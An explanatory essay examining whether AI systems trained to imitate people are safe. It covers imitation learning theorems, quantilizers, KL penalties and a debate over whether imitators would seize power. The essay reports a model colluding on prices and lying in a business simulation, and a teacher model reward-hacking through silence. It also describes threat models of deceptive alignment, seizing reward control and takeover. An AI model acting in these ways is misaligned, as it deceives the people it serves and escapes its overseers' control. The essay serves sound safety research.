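# Whether human-typical AI strategies are safe, given the harmful tactics in human data

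## Models that imitate people, and why that seems reassuring

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Such models power assistants like ChatGPT and Claude. They learn mostly from human writing, so they tend to write, argue and plan in ways people recognise. Some AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, find this somewhat reassuring. If a machine acts as a person would, we have some hope of predicting what it will do and guarding against it. But human writing also covers fraud, blackmail, coups and making weapons, and a model that imitates people well may learn those too.

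### From predicting text to answering questions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, explains for non-specialists how developers build a language model in stages. The first stage is pre-training. The model receives the beginning of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) The training algorithm compares this prediction with the word the author actually wrote, then adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network, called "weights", to make that word slightly more probable. After billions or trillions of examples, and weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the developers have a base model, a very good predictor of text.

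Pre-training lowers the average of −log p(w | c), where c is the text so far and w is the word that came next. This quantity is zero only if the model gave w a probability of 1. The formula has no term for whether the text is true, kind or legal.

To predict text well, a language model has to represent people as well as grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. In the finished version, David gives her a lukewarm reference to protect his own chances. Petty betrayals like this are familiar, and a model that could not represent them would be worse at predicting text. Researchers use the term *persona* for a character like David,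 with coherent traits, that a language model has learned to simulate from text.

In machine learning, a *demonstrator* is the person or population whose behaviour a model learns to copy. A robot arm might have a single demonstrator, the worker who guides it, while a language model has an enormous number. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the language model learns to predict every type of person in its training text, and the context then evokes one type or another. If a text opens like a physician's notes or a swindler's letter, the model will tend to continue it in the same way. An *imitation-trained model* is one that developers have trained to predict what people would write or do, and that therefore acts similarly to them.

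A base model can already serve as a rough assistant. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", perhaps after a few sample conversations in which the Assistant is helpful, so that the most probable continuation is a helpful reply. Post-training makes this behaviour dependable. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward some of the model's own outputs and penalise others. The reward may depend on human preferences or, as in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer passes an automatic check. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mostly refines one persona, the Assistant, out of the many that the base model can simulate, a view they call the persona selection model.

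The automatic check rewards a correct result, however the model reached it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, chose the method partly for that reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argued that copying people's worked solutions limits a model to the level of those solutions and shuts out "non-human-like reasoning pathways". So DeepSeek took a pre-trained base model, skipped the usual fine-tuning on human demonstrations, and rewarded only correct final answers and a fixed layout. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single train of thought. For the version meant for wider use, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of a more conversational, human style of thinking. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

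### Move 37

The usual example of a machine that does not act like a person comes from Go, a board game people have played for more than 2,500 years. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On its 37th move in the second game, AlphaGo left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and played in a different area. The commentators could not make sense of the move, and some professionals thought it was a blunder. "It's not a human move. I've never seen a human play this move," said the European champion Fan Hui, in a Wired report that Snell (2016) quoted in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis recalls that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for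 AlphaGo to win. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a history of the project, AlphaGo first learned how people play from thousands of expert games. It then played repeatedly against different versions of itself, and reinforcement learning strengthened whatever won, even when it differed from how people play. Google put the chance of a person playing move 37 at one in 10,000. If training had stopped after the first stage, a program that faithfully copied its demonstrators, choosing each move as often as they did, would have played it about that rarely.

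Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the only game he won, also had a one-in-10,000 chance of being played, by Google's estimate. People sometimes do things that almost nobody else would do, so unlikely behavior isn't necessarily alien, and copying people doesn't rule it out. But a model that copies people should mostly choose what people mostly choose. A *human-typical strategy* is a way of reaching a goal that we know people use in comparable circumstances. Move 37 fell outside that definition when AlphaGo played it, and move 78 arguably did too, even though a person played it.

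A strange move in Go means, at most, that somebody loses a game. But Quartz's *It's not a human move*, published during the match, linked the move to an old fear that AI will pursue the goals we set it in unforeseen and catastrophic ways. Given that fear, a system that sticks to moves people know seems reassuring.

### The argument in three premises

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, makes a more careful case based on the predictability of AI agents that plan in ordinary language. In its simplest form, the reassuring argument is as follows.

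1. Imitation-trained models use human-typical strategies.
2. People can predict human-typical strategies.
3. What people can predict is safe.

Premises 2 and 3 together imply the *absolute safety claim*, that human-typical strategies carry an acceptably low risk. Premise 1 extends that conclusion to the models. Few people would defend the argument when it is stated this bluntly, but its flaws are easier to see than those in a vaguer feeling that human-like machines are less frightening.

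Premise 1 has a fair amount of support. Older writing on AI risk described single-minded optimisers, the best known of which was a machine that turns the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, May 2025) observes that language models do not behave like that. It attributes this to imitation, since a system that learns by copying people will tend to have roughly their goals as well as their ways of reasoning.

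However, reinforcement learning can pull a model away from human practice, and the same essay warns that models trained heavily this way may "swerve back" towards the alien. The evidence is mixed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found no fundamentally new reasoning patterns in the models it examined, and *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) cites analyses in which such training often sharpens what the base model could already do. Premise 1 therefore holds only in part, but we can grant it for the sake of argument because the other two premises have their own problems.

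Premise 2 depends on what it means to predict something. A bank knows that thieves will use some of its customers' cards tomorrow, roughly how many, and how thieves usually get the numbers, but it can't tell which payments will be fraudulent. Card fraud is *predictable in kind*, meaning that we know it happens, roughly how often, and roughly how it works. It is much less *predictable in the instance*, which would mean that we can tell in time that a particular act by a particular actor is fraud.

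These two sorts of knowledge allow different precautions. If the bank knows what kind of fraud to expect, it can set money aside for refunds, cap the size of certain payments and warn its customers. To stop a particular fraudulent payment, it has to recognise that payment before the money has gone. Its software sometimes does this, but it also sometimes blocks an honest customer who is buying petrol in an unfamiliar town.

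Human-typical strategies are mostly predictable in kind, because people have used them for a long time and written a great deal about them. Premise 2 is true in that sense. Premise 3 is appealing in the other sense, because we would be fairly safe if we could recognise every harmful act in time and had the means to stop it. But the argument needs "predict" to mean the same thing in both premises, and neither meaning makes both look true.

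### The objection, and a retreat to firmer ground

Even without the slip over "predict", premise 3 conflicts with how people behave. They commit fraud, manipulate one another, seize power by force and build weapons, all often enough that none of it is surprising. A *familiar harm* is one done by a method that people have used before and described. An imitation-trained model's training data includes such descriptions.

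*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes this objection. People are agents with goals and are not reliably benign, so a model that learns from their writing can be expected to learn malicious behaviour along with language and reasoning. The paper includes self-preservation and the pursuit of power among the things the model would learn. The AI Frontiers essay reaches much the same conclusion by arguing that humans, who are as human-like as anything could be, pose a catastrophic risk to humanity.

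Marks and colleagues give an example of how ordinary such conduct can look. In a simulation, the model Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. Both are familiar human tactics, unlike AlphaGo's move 37. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI behaviour generally to "look familiar to humans", with roots in traits like megalomania or resentment. They think this will help people who inspect models for trouble, because those people will know what to look for. That is a reasonable hope, but a model can still behave harmfully even if inspectors know which behaviour to look for.

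A defender of imitation can accept all this, give up the absolute safety claim, and keep the *comparative safety claim* that human-typical strategies are less dangerous than novel ones, other things being equal. A *novel harm* is one that comes about by a method that, as far as anyone knows, no person has used or foreseen. Societies have had centuries to build defences against theft and lying, including audits, locks, criminal law and ordinary suspicion. They have only whatever general-purpose defences happen to work against a method nobody has imagined. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the source of the objection, also partly supports this reply. It notes that people have some protection against manipulation by other people, but that a far more capable AI might discover manipulation strategies quite unlike any they are ready for, much as Go programs found strategies that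 the best players had not envisioned.

This is a far weaker claim than the one it replaces, and it can be true even if both kinds of strategy are intolerable. It also depends on "other things being equal", which means that the same actor uses the familiar and the novel method with the same reach and the same targets. Real cases may not meet that condition. The objection in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is strongest where a system can act faster and on a larger scale than the people it learned from, and scale can outweigh the difference between familiar and novel methods. Suppose a familiar scam fools one recipient in a hundred and a novel one fools one in ten. Per message, the familiar scam is ten times safer. But if a model sends the familiar scam to ten million people and somebody sends the novel one to ten thousand, the familiar scam has 100,000 victims and the novel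 one has 1,000.

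## What faithful imitation guarantees, and what it does not

The reassuring argument begins with the premise that imitation-trained models use human-typical strategies. In the strongest version of this premise, training produces a perfect imitator, which does each thing exactly as often as its demonstrator would in the same situation. No real model is that faithful, but if even a perfect imitator would be unsafe in some respect, better imitation won't fix the problem.

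### Three acts, perfectly copied

If the probability that a bookkeeper sets fire to the office is 0 in all circumstances, it is also 0 for a perfect imitator of that bookkeeper, no matter how many copies the company runs or for how long. This is the best guarantee imitation offers, but we can rarely confirm that a probability is 0. If we watch the bookkeeper on 10,000 occasions and see no fires, a standard rule of thumb (divide three by the number of observations) lets us conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the probability is below about 3 in 10,000.

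Perhaps the bookkeeper also deletes a record to hide a mistake on one occasion in 1,000. The imitator does so equally often. Each occasion is as risky as it was with the bookkeeper, but a company that uses the imitator on a million occasions should expect about 1,000 deleted records.

Suppose the bookkeeper falsifies the accounts 30% of the time when they look bad and the boss is demanding better ones. If training works correctly, the imitator will falsify them just as often. A model that did so only 10% of the time would be a less accurate copy, and training that rewards accuracy alone would push the rate back up to 30%.

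How often an imitator does harm also depends on which situations it is given. If the accounts look bad in one month out of 50, and the bookkeeper falsifies them in 30% of those months, then the bookkeeper falsifies them in 0.6% of all months. But a company might well give the imitator only the bad months, because its staff dislike them. The imitator would then falsify 30% of the accounts it handled, even though it copied the bookkeeper perfectly.

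### Learning to imitate from examples

A real learner has to work out what its demonstrator would do from a limited number of examples. This is easiest when the task starts afresh each time, like a video game. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed the most direct method, which trains a model to predict an expert's recorded actions. The learner chooses from a set of candidate *policies*, meaning rules that assign a probability to every action in every situation. Suppose the expert's true policy is one of N candidates and the learner sees n complete demonstrations. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the expert's is at most 2 log(N/δ)/n. (Hellinger distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Logarithms in this section are natural ones.)

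With a million candidates, a million demonstrations and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.000037. If the expert never causes an outcome, the learner causes it with a probability of at most about 4 in 100,000. If the expert causes it in one run out of 1,000, the learner's probability is at most about 1.4 in 1,000. If the expert causes it in 30% of runs, the learner's probability is between about 29.3% and 30.7%, so the guarantee that limits rare harms also ensures that the learner causes common ones nearly as often as the expert does.

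Many real tasks can't be restarted after a mistake. A driver who wrecks the only car, for example, can't try again. An early mistake may also lead the learner into situations the demonstrator would never have been in, where the examples are little help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner for this harder setting. It starts with a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy, called demonstrator models, and a prior weight for each. At every step it does the following:

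1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using the actions that the demonstrator has chosen so far.
2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. The programmers choose α, and a smaller α keeps more models.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives, and takes the action with that probability.
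4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose instead.

Suppose three models remain, and they assign probabilities of 0, 5% and 40% to the bookkeeper padding an invoice. The lowest figure is 0, so the learner never pads an invoice on its own. The models assign probabilities of 100%, 95% and 60% to an honest invoice, so the learner writes an honest one 60% of the time and asks the bookkeeper the other 40%. If the bookkeeper's answers later rule out the third model, the learner asks only 5% of the time.

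Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner's questions become rarer, because the sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities over an unlimited future has a finite expected value. They also tested the learner on a toy problem, in which it imitates a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. A client who sees strong evidence that someone other than the agent is choosing quits. The learner started with about half a million demonstrator models. It asked for help about 487 times on average over 32,768 time steps, around 12,000 of which brought a request. No client quit in 20 runs.

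### A theorem about unlikely events

The main safety result is Theorem 5, "Preserving Unlikeliness". Let p be the probability that a bad event B would happen within t steps if the demonstrator acted throughout. Let D be the event that B happens when the learner is acting and the true demonstrator model always stays among the kept ones. Then

P(D) ≤ t²s / [log(t²s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3))]³

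where s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12). Here |A| is the number of available actions and w is the prior weight on the true demonstrator model. As p falls towards 0, so does the bound, which means that sufficiently unlikely events remain unlikely.

The theorem assumes that the true demonstrator is one of the models on the list and that the environment is "fair", meaning that an action has the same consequences whether the learner or the demonstrator chose it. It also assumes that the demonstrator doesn't behave differently depending on who chose earlier actions. The programmers have to set α well below w, because the probability that the true model is never dropped is at least 1 − α/w. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for estimating w, and that in many realistic settings no model on the list will match the demonstrator exactly.

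Even when all the assumptions hold, the bound is extremely loose. With two actions, a single step, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, s is 2 × 10¹² × 2,412, or about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. If the demonstrator commits the bad act 30% of the time, the theorem's upper bound on the learner's probability of committing it is about 250 billion. If the demonstrator commits it one time in a billion, the bound is still about 53 billion. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so neither bound rules anything out. The bound drops below 1 only when the demonstrator's probability of the bad act is below roughly e^(−169,000), a decimal point followed by more than 73,000 zeros. There is also a chance of up to 1% that the learner discards the true model, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

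These numbers reflect a loose proof more than a dangerous learner. For a single step, the design gives a much better bound of 2p, because the bad act can happen in two ways, each with probability at most p. The learner may choose it unprompted, with probability at most p because the true model is among the kept ones and the learner uses the lowest probability any of them gives. Or the learner may ask the demonstrator, who may choose it. An act with probability 0 stays at 0, and one with probability 1 in 1,000 rises to at most 2 in 1,000. Over t steps the doubling could compound to 2^t, so very long runs need a different kind of proof, such as the one behind Theorem 5.

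For the falsified accounts, the direct bound is 60%, which is too high to be reassuring. A better proof would not solve the problem, because another theorem in the same paper shows that the learner's probabilities converge towards the demonstrator's. A learner that works exactly as intended will therefore end up falsifying accounts about 30% of the time.

### Choosing among the best human plans

Companies usually want an AI system to do better than the people it copies, so developers make it favor actions that score well on some goal. How much can this increase the probability of a harmful act?

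Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise between imitating and optimising called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution over plans, which might weight each plan by how likely a person is to carry it out. It ranks the plans by how well they should achieve the stated goal, then picks at random from the best fraction q. With q = 1, this is plain imitation. With q = 0.01, the system picks from the best 1% of what people might do and should rarely choose the bizarre plans that a pure optimiser might find.

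The safety bound takes one line to derive. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a under the human distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the best fraction q and scales up what remains by 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, a fact that Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a does, which can't be negative. Then

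Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of human plans. If human plans have an expected cost of 0.002 and q = 0.01, the bound is 0.2, which may be acceptable depending on the units. The bound holds even if nobody has listed the harms in advance.

But suppose 1% of human plans are fraudulent, and q is again 0.01. The bound on the probability of fraud is 0.01/0.01 = 1, so every plan the quantilizer selects may be fraudulent. This happens if the fraudulent plans score best. They may well do so, because people often commit fraud to raise a number they are paid to raise, and a goal like "maximise reported profit" doesn't distinguish real profit from invented profit. The rate of the bookkeeper's deleted records could rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 at q = 0.01, and that of the falsified accounts from 30% to 100% at any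 q of 0.3 or less.

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, probably because their departures from the human distribution compound. A system that picks from the better half of the options at each of ten successive decisions can make a particular sequence of choices up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as it would be under the human distribution. To keep the original bound, the system has to quantilize once, over whole plans.

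Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. In a version of the Atari game Video Pinball, for instance, an optimiser could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers beat the pure optimisers on the true objective in all three tasks. One quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation in a task with a hopping robot, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey also showed that quantilizing's theoretical guarantee is useful if the score mostly overrates plans, as it does when it overlooks harms, but is lost if the score can also underrate plans by any amount.

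Best-of-N sampling, a common technique, works similarly. A model drafts N answers and a scoring program picks the best. If each draft has probability p of containing some harmful act, the chosen answer contains it with probability at most Np, so N takes the place of 1/q. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes the scoring more pessimistic and proves that this improves on ordinary best-of-N sampling in a deliberately simplified setting.

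### Staying close to a learned model of people

The derivation above assumes that the system draws its plans from the true human distribution. Developers have only a base model, which is an estimate of that distribution, and the difference matters a great deal.

Developers have often used a penalty based on *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* to stop reinforcement learning from pulling a language model too far from its base model. The KL divergence from a new policy π to a base policy β is the average of log(π/β) over the actions π takes. In the standard formula, which Lambert gives in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, the system maximises its reward minus a constant times this divergence. If the base policy takes an action with probability p, a new policy that always takes that action has a divergence of log(1/p). This is infinite when p is 0, about 6.9 nats (the unit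 used with natural logarithms) when p is 1 in 1,000, and only 1.2 nats when p is 30%.

An infinite penalty for acts that people never commit would be a very good safety property, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it can disappear when the base policy is a learned model of people. Suppose people never commit some act, but the learned model was trained on too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A new policy that commits the act one time in 1,000 matches the learned model exactly, so it incurs no penalty, even though its divergence from the people themselves is infinite.

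Their main theorem shows that a capable optimiser can exploit this gap. The learned model in the proof is Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that combines every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof goes roughly as follows.

For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is a second hypothesis that people behave the same way until some event E happens, and from then on do whatever maximises the reward. E can be any event that has never happened before and that a short program can describe. Both hypotheses fit all data from before E equally well. The second needs a slightly longer program, say Δ bits longer, so its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first's. The predictor therefore has to assign some probability to people maximising reward once E happens. A system under a KL penalty can wait for E and then maximise reward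 itself, incurring a one-off penalty when it switches and little more afterwards. If Δ were 20 bits, the one-off penalty would be about 14 nats.

Δ depends on the lengths of the shortest programs for the reward function, for E, and for a number that combines the target reward with the predictor's probability for the history so far, plus a small constant. It doesn't depend on how well people behave. If the system can get the most reward by seizing control of its own reward, it can do so with a small Δ, even though nobody in the training data did anything like it.

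More data barely helps. Events that have never happened do become harder to describe as the record of human behaviour grows, which gives some protection, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

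They also ran an experiment in which they fine-tuned Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher chatting with a student, and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. An unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. The teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the 20-nat teacher learned to collect this steadily by saying nothing. It used much of its KL budget early to establish mutual silence, which then took little to maintain. The 10-nat teacher moved toward the same strategy with moderate success. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's in about 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher's in about 85%.

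Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that small a share of real teaching conversations features a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy was closer to the learned model than to the people it imitates, as the theory predicts. But the teacher's silence was far from catastrophic, and it was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The experiment supports the claim that optimisers can steer a base model into simple, unhumanlike behaviour without moving far from it, but it doesn't test whether the best-rewarded strategies are simple in general, which the theorem also relies on.

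### Pessimism and asking for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious learner of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda as the base policy. That learner gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible demonstrator model gives it, so as long as the true model is among them, the learner's probability is never higher than the demonstrator's. Any policy within a given KL budget of the cautious learner is then within the same budget of the real demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

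This makes the penalty infinite again for acts that people never commit. However, nobody yet knows how to compute such a learner, or a trustworthy approximation of it, at the scale of a language model. The system would also sometimes have to stop and ask a person. In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the plan works only until we want an AI to do something we couldn't do ourselves. The paper accepts that staying near human behaviour may sacrifice some of what a superhuman system could achieve, but it still aims for "decently-superhuman performance" without catastrophe.

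Even a perfect version would allow the bookkeeper's worse habits. With a budget of 10 nats measured against the real bookkeeper, a system could be certain to commit any single act that the bookkeeper commits more than once in 22,000 occasions, including deleting records or falsifying accounts. The paper's guarantee explicitly covers only things the demonstrators never attempt.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found that a KL penalty can also fail because of errors in the reward. If these errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not vanishingly rare, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. With light-tailed errors the penalty can work well, and the reward models they measured looked light-tailed. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the reward model to be pessimistic,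 so that it doesn't overrate unfamiliar responses. In its experiments, a system trained on the pessimistic reward did better without a KL penalty than with one. This is encouraging, but without the penalty, safety depends on the quality of the reward rather than on resemblance to people.

Many developers have since dropped the penalty. The 2024 paper could assume that all leading language models used one. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe for training models to reason, removed it on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway, and used a simple check of the final answer as the reward. Lambert reports that newer systems such as GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also have no KL penalty to a reference model. In one of Lambert's own projects, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe left it out. According to research that Lambert cites,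 reinforcement learning tends to find solutions near the original model even without a penalty, but this tendency sets no limit on how far a system can move from that model.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show that if some mistakes are irreparable, a learner must in general either consult a mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But they also show that if how the mentor acts is simple enough to learn by standard methods, the learner can ask less and less often, and its shortfall compared with the mentor shrinks towards zero.

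That shortfall is measured against the mentor, as it is in the later *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), where the aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does. A mentor who avoids catastrophe with probability 99.9% at each of 1,000 steps gets through all of them about 37% of the time, and so would a learner with no shortfall.

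## Whether human conduct is a safe standard to copy

A perfect copy of a person is as safe as that person would be in the same position. Whether that is safe enough depends on how people behave and on the positions we put the copies in. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, two of the designers of the cautious learner described above, argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction.

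### Why an imitator would probably not cause extinction

The argument has four steps:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, to the point of making everyone else defenceless.
2. Very few humans who gained such control would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took total control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human on both counts, and easy to tell apart from one.
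4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

The last step relies on training, which penalises differences between the imitator and a person. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who expects an imitator to cause extinction has to explain carefully, at every step, how the training would fail.

Cohen and Hutter answer six such explanations, most of which involve one part of the program taking control of the rest to pursue its own goals. One comes from the researcher David Krueger, who argues that "do X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a human would". A learner that prefers simple explanations might therefore model the people it observes as perfect planners, and the perfect plan for almost anything might begin with taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that nobody in the data has ever planned like that. Even someone who spends hours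 on the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from someone who first takes over the world to make sure the paper turns out well.

Krueger and Cohen had already discussed this under Cohen's forum post *Just Imitate Humans?*. Krueger thought the reply was very good but was unsure whether it settled the matter, because neural networks often seem to learn in jumps. A network might learn to plan in general before it learned the limits and shortcuts of human planning, and it could be dangerous in the meantime. Cohen and Hutter's argument is about a learner that already imitates well, so it doesn't cover that period.

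Another of the six explanations is *deceptive alignment*, in which a program imitates people during training only to keep training from changing its real goals, then pursues those goals after release. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training, the scheming part of such a program would have nothing useful to do except approve the output of the part that imitates people. "A rock could do that," they write, so training should replace the scheming part with something simpler. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, partly because it depends on how the network is built.

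Even if all six replies succeed, the conclusion is narrow. It concerns only extinction, so it would still hold if a copy ruled everyone as a tyrant, or killed billions of people and spared the rest. It also excludes AI agents that plan over the long term and whose developers reward competence instead of resemblance to people. Cohen and Hutter think such agents pose a serious risk of extinction and want regulators to restrict them. The conclusion does not clearly cover today's leading language models. Cohen and colleagues described these as reinforcement learning agents constrained by a predictive model, and many developers have since removed that constraint.

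### Unable or unwilling?

In April 2024, Vasco Grilo (2024) shared an earlier version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. Matthew Barnett replied that he agreed with the conclusion but found the argument weak. He argued that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has ever been able to, so we can't infer that people would choose not to if they could.

The objection is easier to see if we split the probability in two:

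P(takes total control) = P(is able to) × P(takes it, if able)

The left side has been zero throughout history, but the first factor on the right has also been zero, or close to it, for everyone who ever lived. The product would have been zero whether one person in a million or nine in ten would have used the opportunity. To estimate the second factor, we would need to observe people who had the opportunity, and there haven't been any. The claim that few people would accept extinction lacks the same evidence. Barnett was "pretty confident" of it, but pointed out that it is an extrapolation that thousands of years of history don't directly support.

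Cohen and Hutter offer a partial defence in their answer to a scenario by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a model comes to believe that it is the superintelligent villain of a story and acts the part. They observe that human authors don't know how to take over the world, and a good imitator copies that inability along with human motives. The model may describe a takeover, but its description won't work as a plan for a real one.

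This defence works only while the imitator's abilities stay human. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen asked whether very many imitators, running much faster than human thought, could police the world well enough to stop anyone building a dangerous AI. Imitators that could do this would have an ability that none of their demonstrators had, and we know very little about how people would use it. Barnett thinks imitators are probably safe, but only because they are unlikely to become that powerful. Almost any design is safe if it is weak enough, so Barnett would not rely on weakness in the long run.

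Grilo first answered that wealth has diminishing returns. Someone with $10 million has little reason to take risks to reach $10 trillion, because the extra money would add little to their family and friends' happiness. A good imitator would share this contentment. Barnett agreed that this would probably make imitators less willing to take very large risks.

But diminishing returns don't make people unwilling to take power when the risk is small. Suppose a person's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption in economics. This person has $10 million and can bid for $10 trillion, but would be left with $10,000 if the bid failed. Success would add about 13.8 units of satisfaction and failure would remove about 6.9, so the person should take the gamble only if the chance of success is above one in three. Diminishing returns therefore restrain people mostly while great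 power is hard to get, which is the condition that Barnett worried might change. People also want power for reasons that have little to do with comfort.

Grilo added that very few people would want $10 trillion without the broad consent of others. Barnett disagreed and would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would want it, assuming they could get the money and keep it. If the share is 10%, and ten imitators each copy a different person chosen at random, the probability that at least one imitator would want the money is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

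Grilo also answered that people usually gain power gradually, so a good imitator would avoid gaining it too fast. Barnett replied that the pace reflects what people can do more than what they want. Both explanations fit past behaviour and lead to different predictions only once a faster route to power exists, so training on that behaviour can't show us which one a model has learned.

Grilo had better grounds for expecting many imitators. New inventions have usually spread through the economy, and rival systems would limit what any one of them could do. However, the protection would then come from a balance of power, as Barnett pointed out, and would have little to do with human-like motives. It would also be weaker if the rivals were copies of the same model, with the same dispositions. Grilo conceded that a random person suddenly gaining control over all humanity would create a significant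 risk of tyranny, but thought this very unlikely.

Geoffrey Miller, another commenter, asked whom the AI would be imitating, since some extremists have called for mass death or even extinction. Grilo answered that such groups can't afford to train the most powerful models (Google's Gemini cost about $630 million), and that few people who call for extinction would be willing to cause it. These points are reasonable, but a group doesn't have to train its own model if the leading ones have already learned to simulate extremists along with other writers.

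### Human safety problems

Sudden great power is only one of the conditions in which we have little experience of how people behave. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI safety, calls the general difficulty "human safety problems". Machine learning systems can fail under *distributional shift*, when they meet conditions that their training didn't include. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* gives the example of a cleaning robot trained in a factory, which may behave dangerously in an office. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be any more robust than these systems, and warns that even well-meaning AI could corrupt those values by accident.

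If Dai is right, we trust other people on the basis of a limited test. The Issawiki entry quotes a writer who compares a human to a badly designed AI that has passed safety tests in only a narrow range of conditions. It also quotes a comment that people are friendly largely because they need to cooperate with others of similar power, and that they often stop being friendly when they gain a lot of power. If so, an AI that copied humans faithfully would turn unfriendly as it grew more powerful, even if nothing had gone wrong in its training. The commenter offers this only as a "pessimistic thought", and plenty of people keep promises that nobody could force them to keep. But we don't know how many would still do so if they had far more power than anyone has had.

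An AI that imitates a person could fail in unfamiliar conditions by correctly copying the person's bad behaviour there. It could also fail when the person would behave well, because it has no examples from such conditions and guesses wrong. Better training can correct only the wrong guesses.

In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen outlines a plan to train a program to imitate a group of people living in a house with a computer, who would look at images and videos and respond at the keyboard. He suggested choosing happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. That seems a sensible way to choose demonstrators, but their imitations would then help to police the world, a very different situation from the one in the house. Dai, commenting on the post, thought the idea worth investigating but worried that people, and therefore their imitations, might not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

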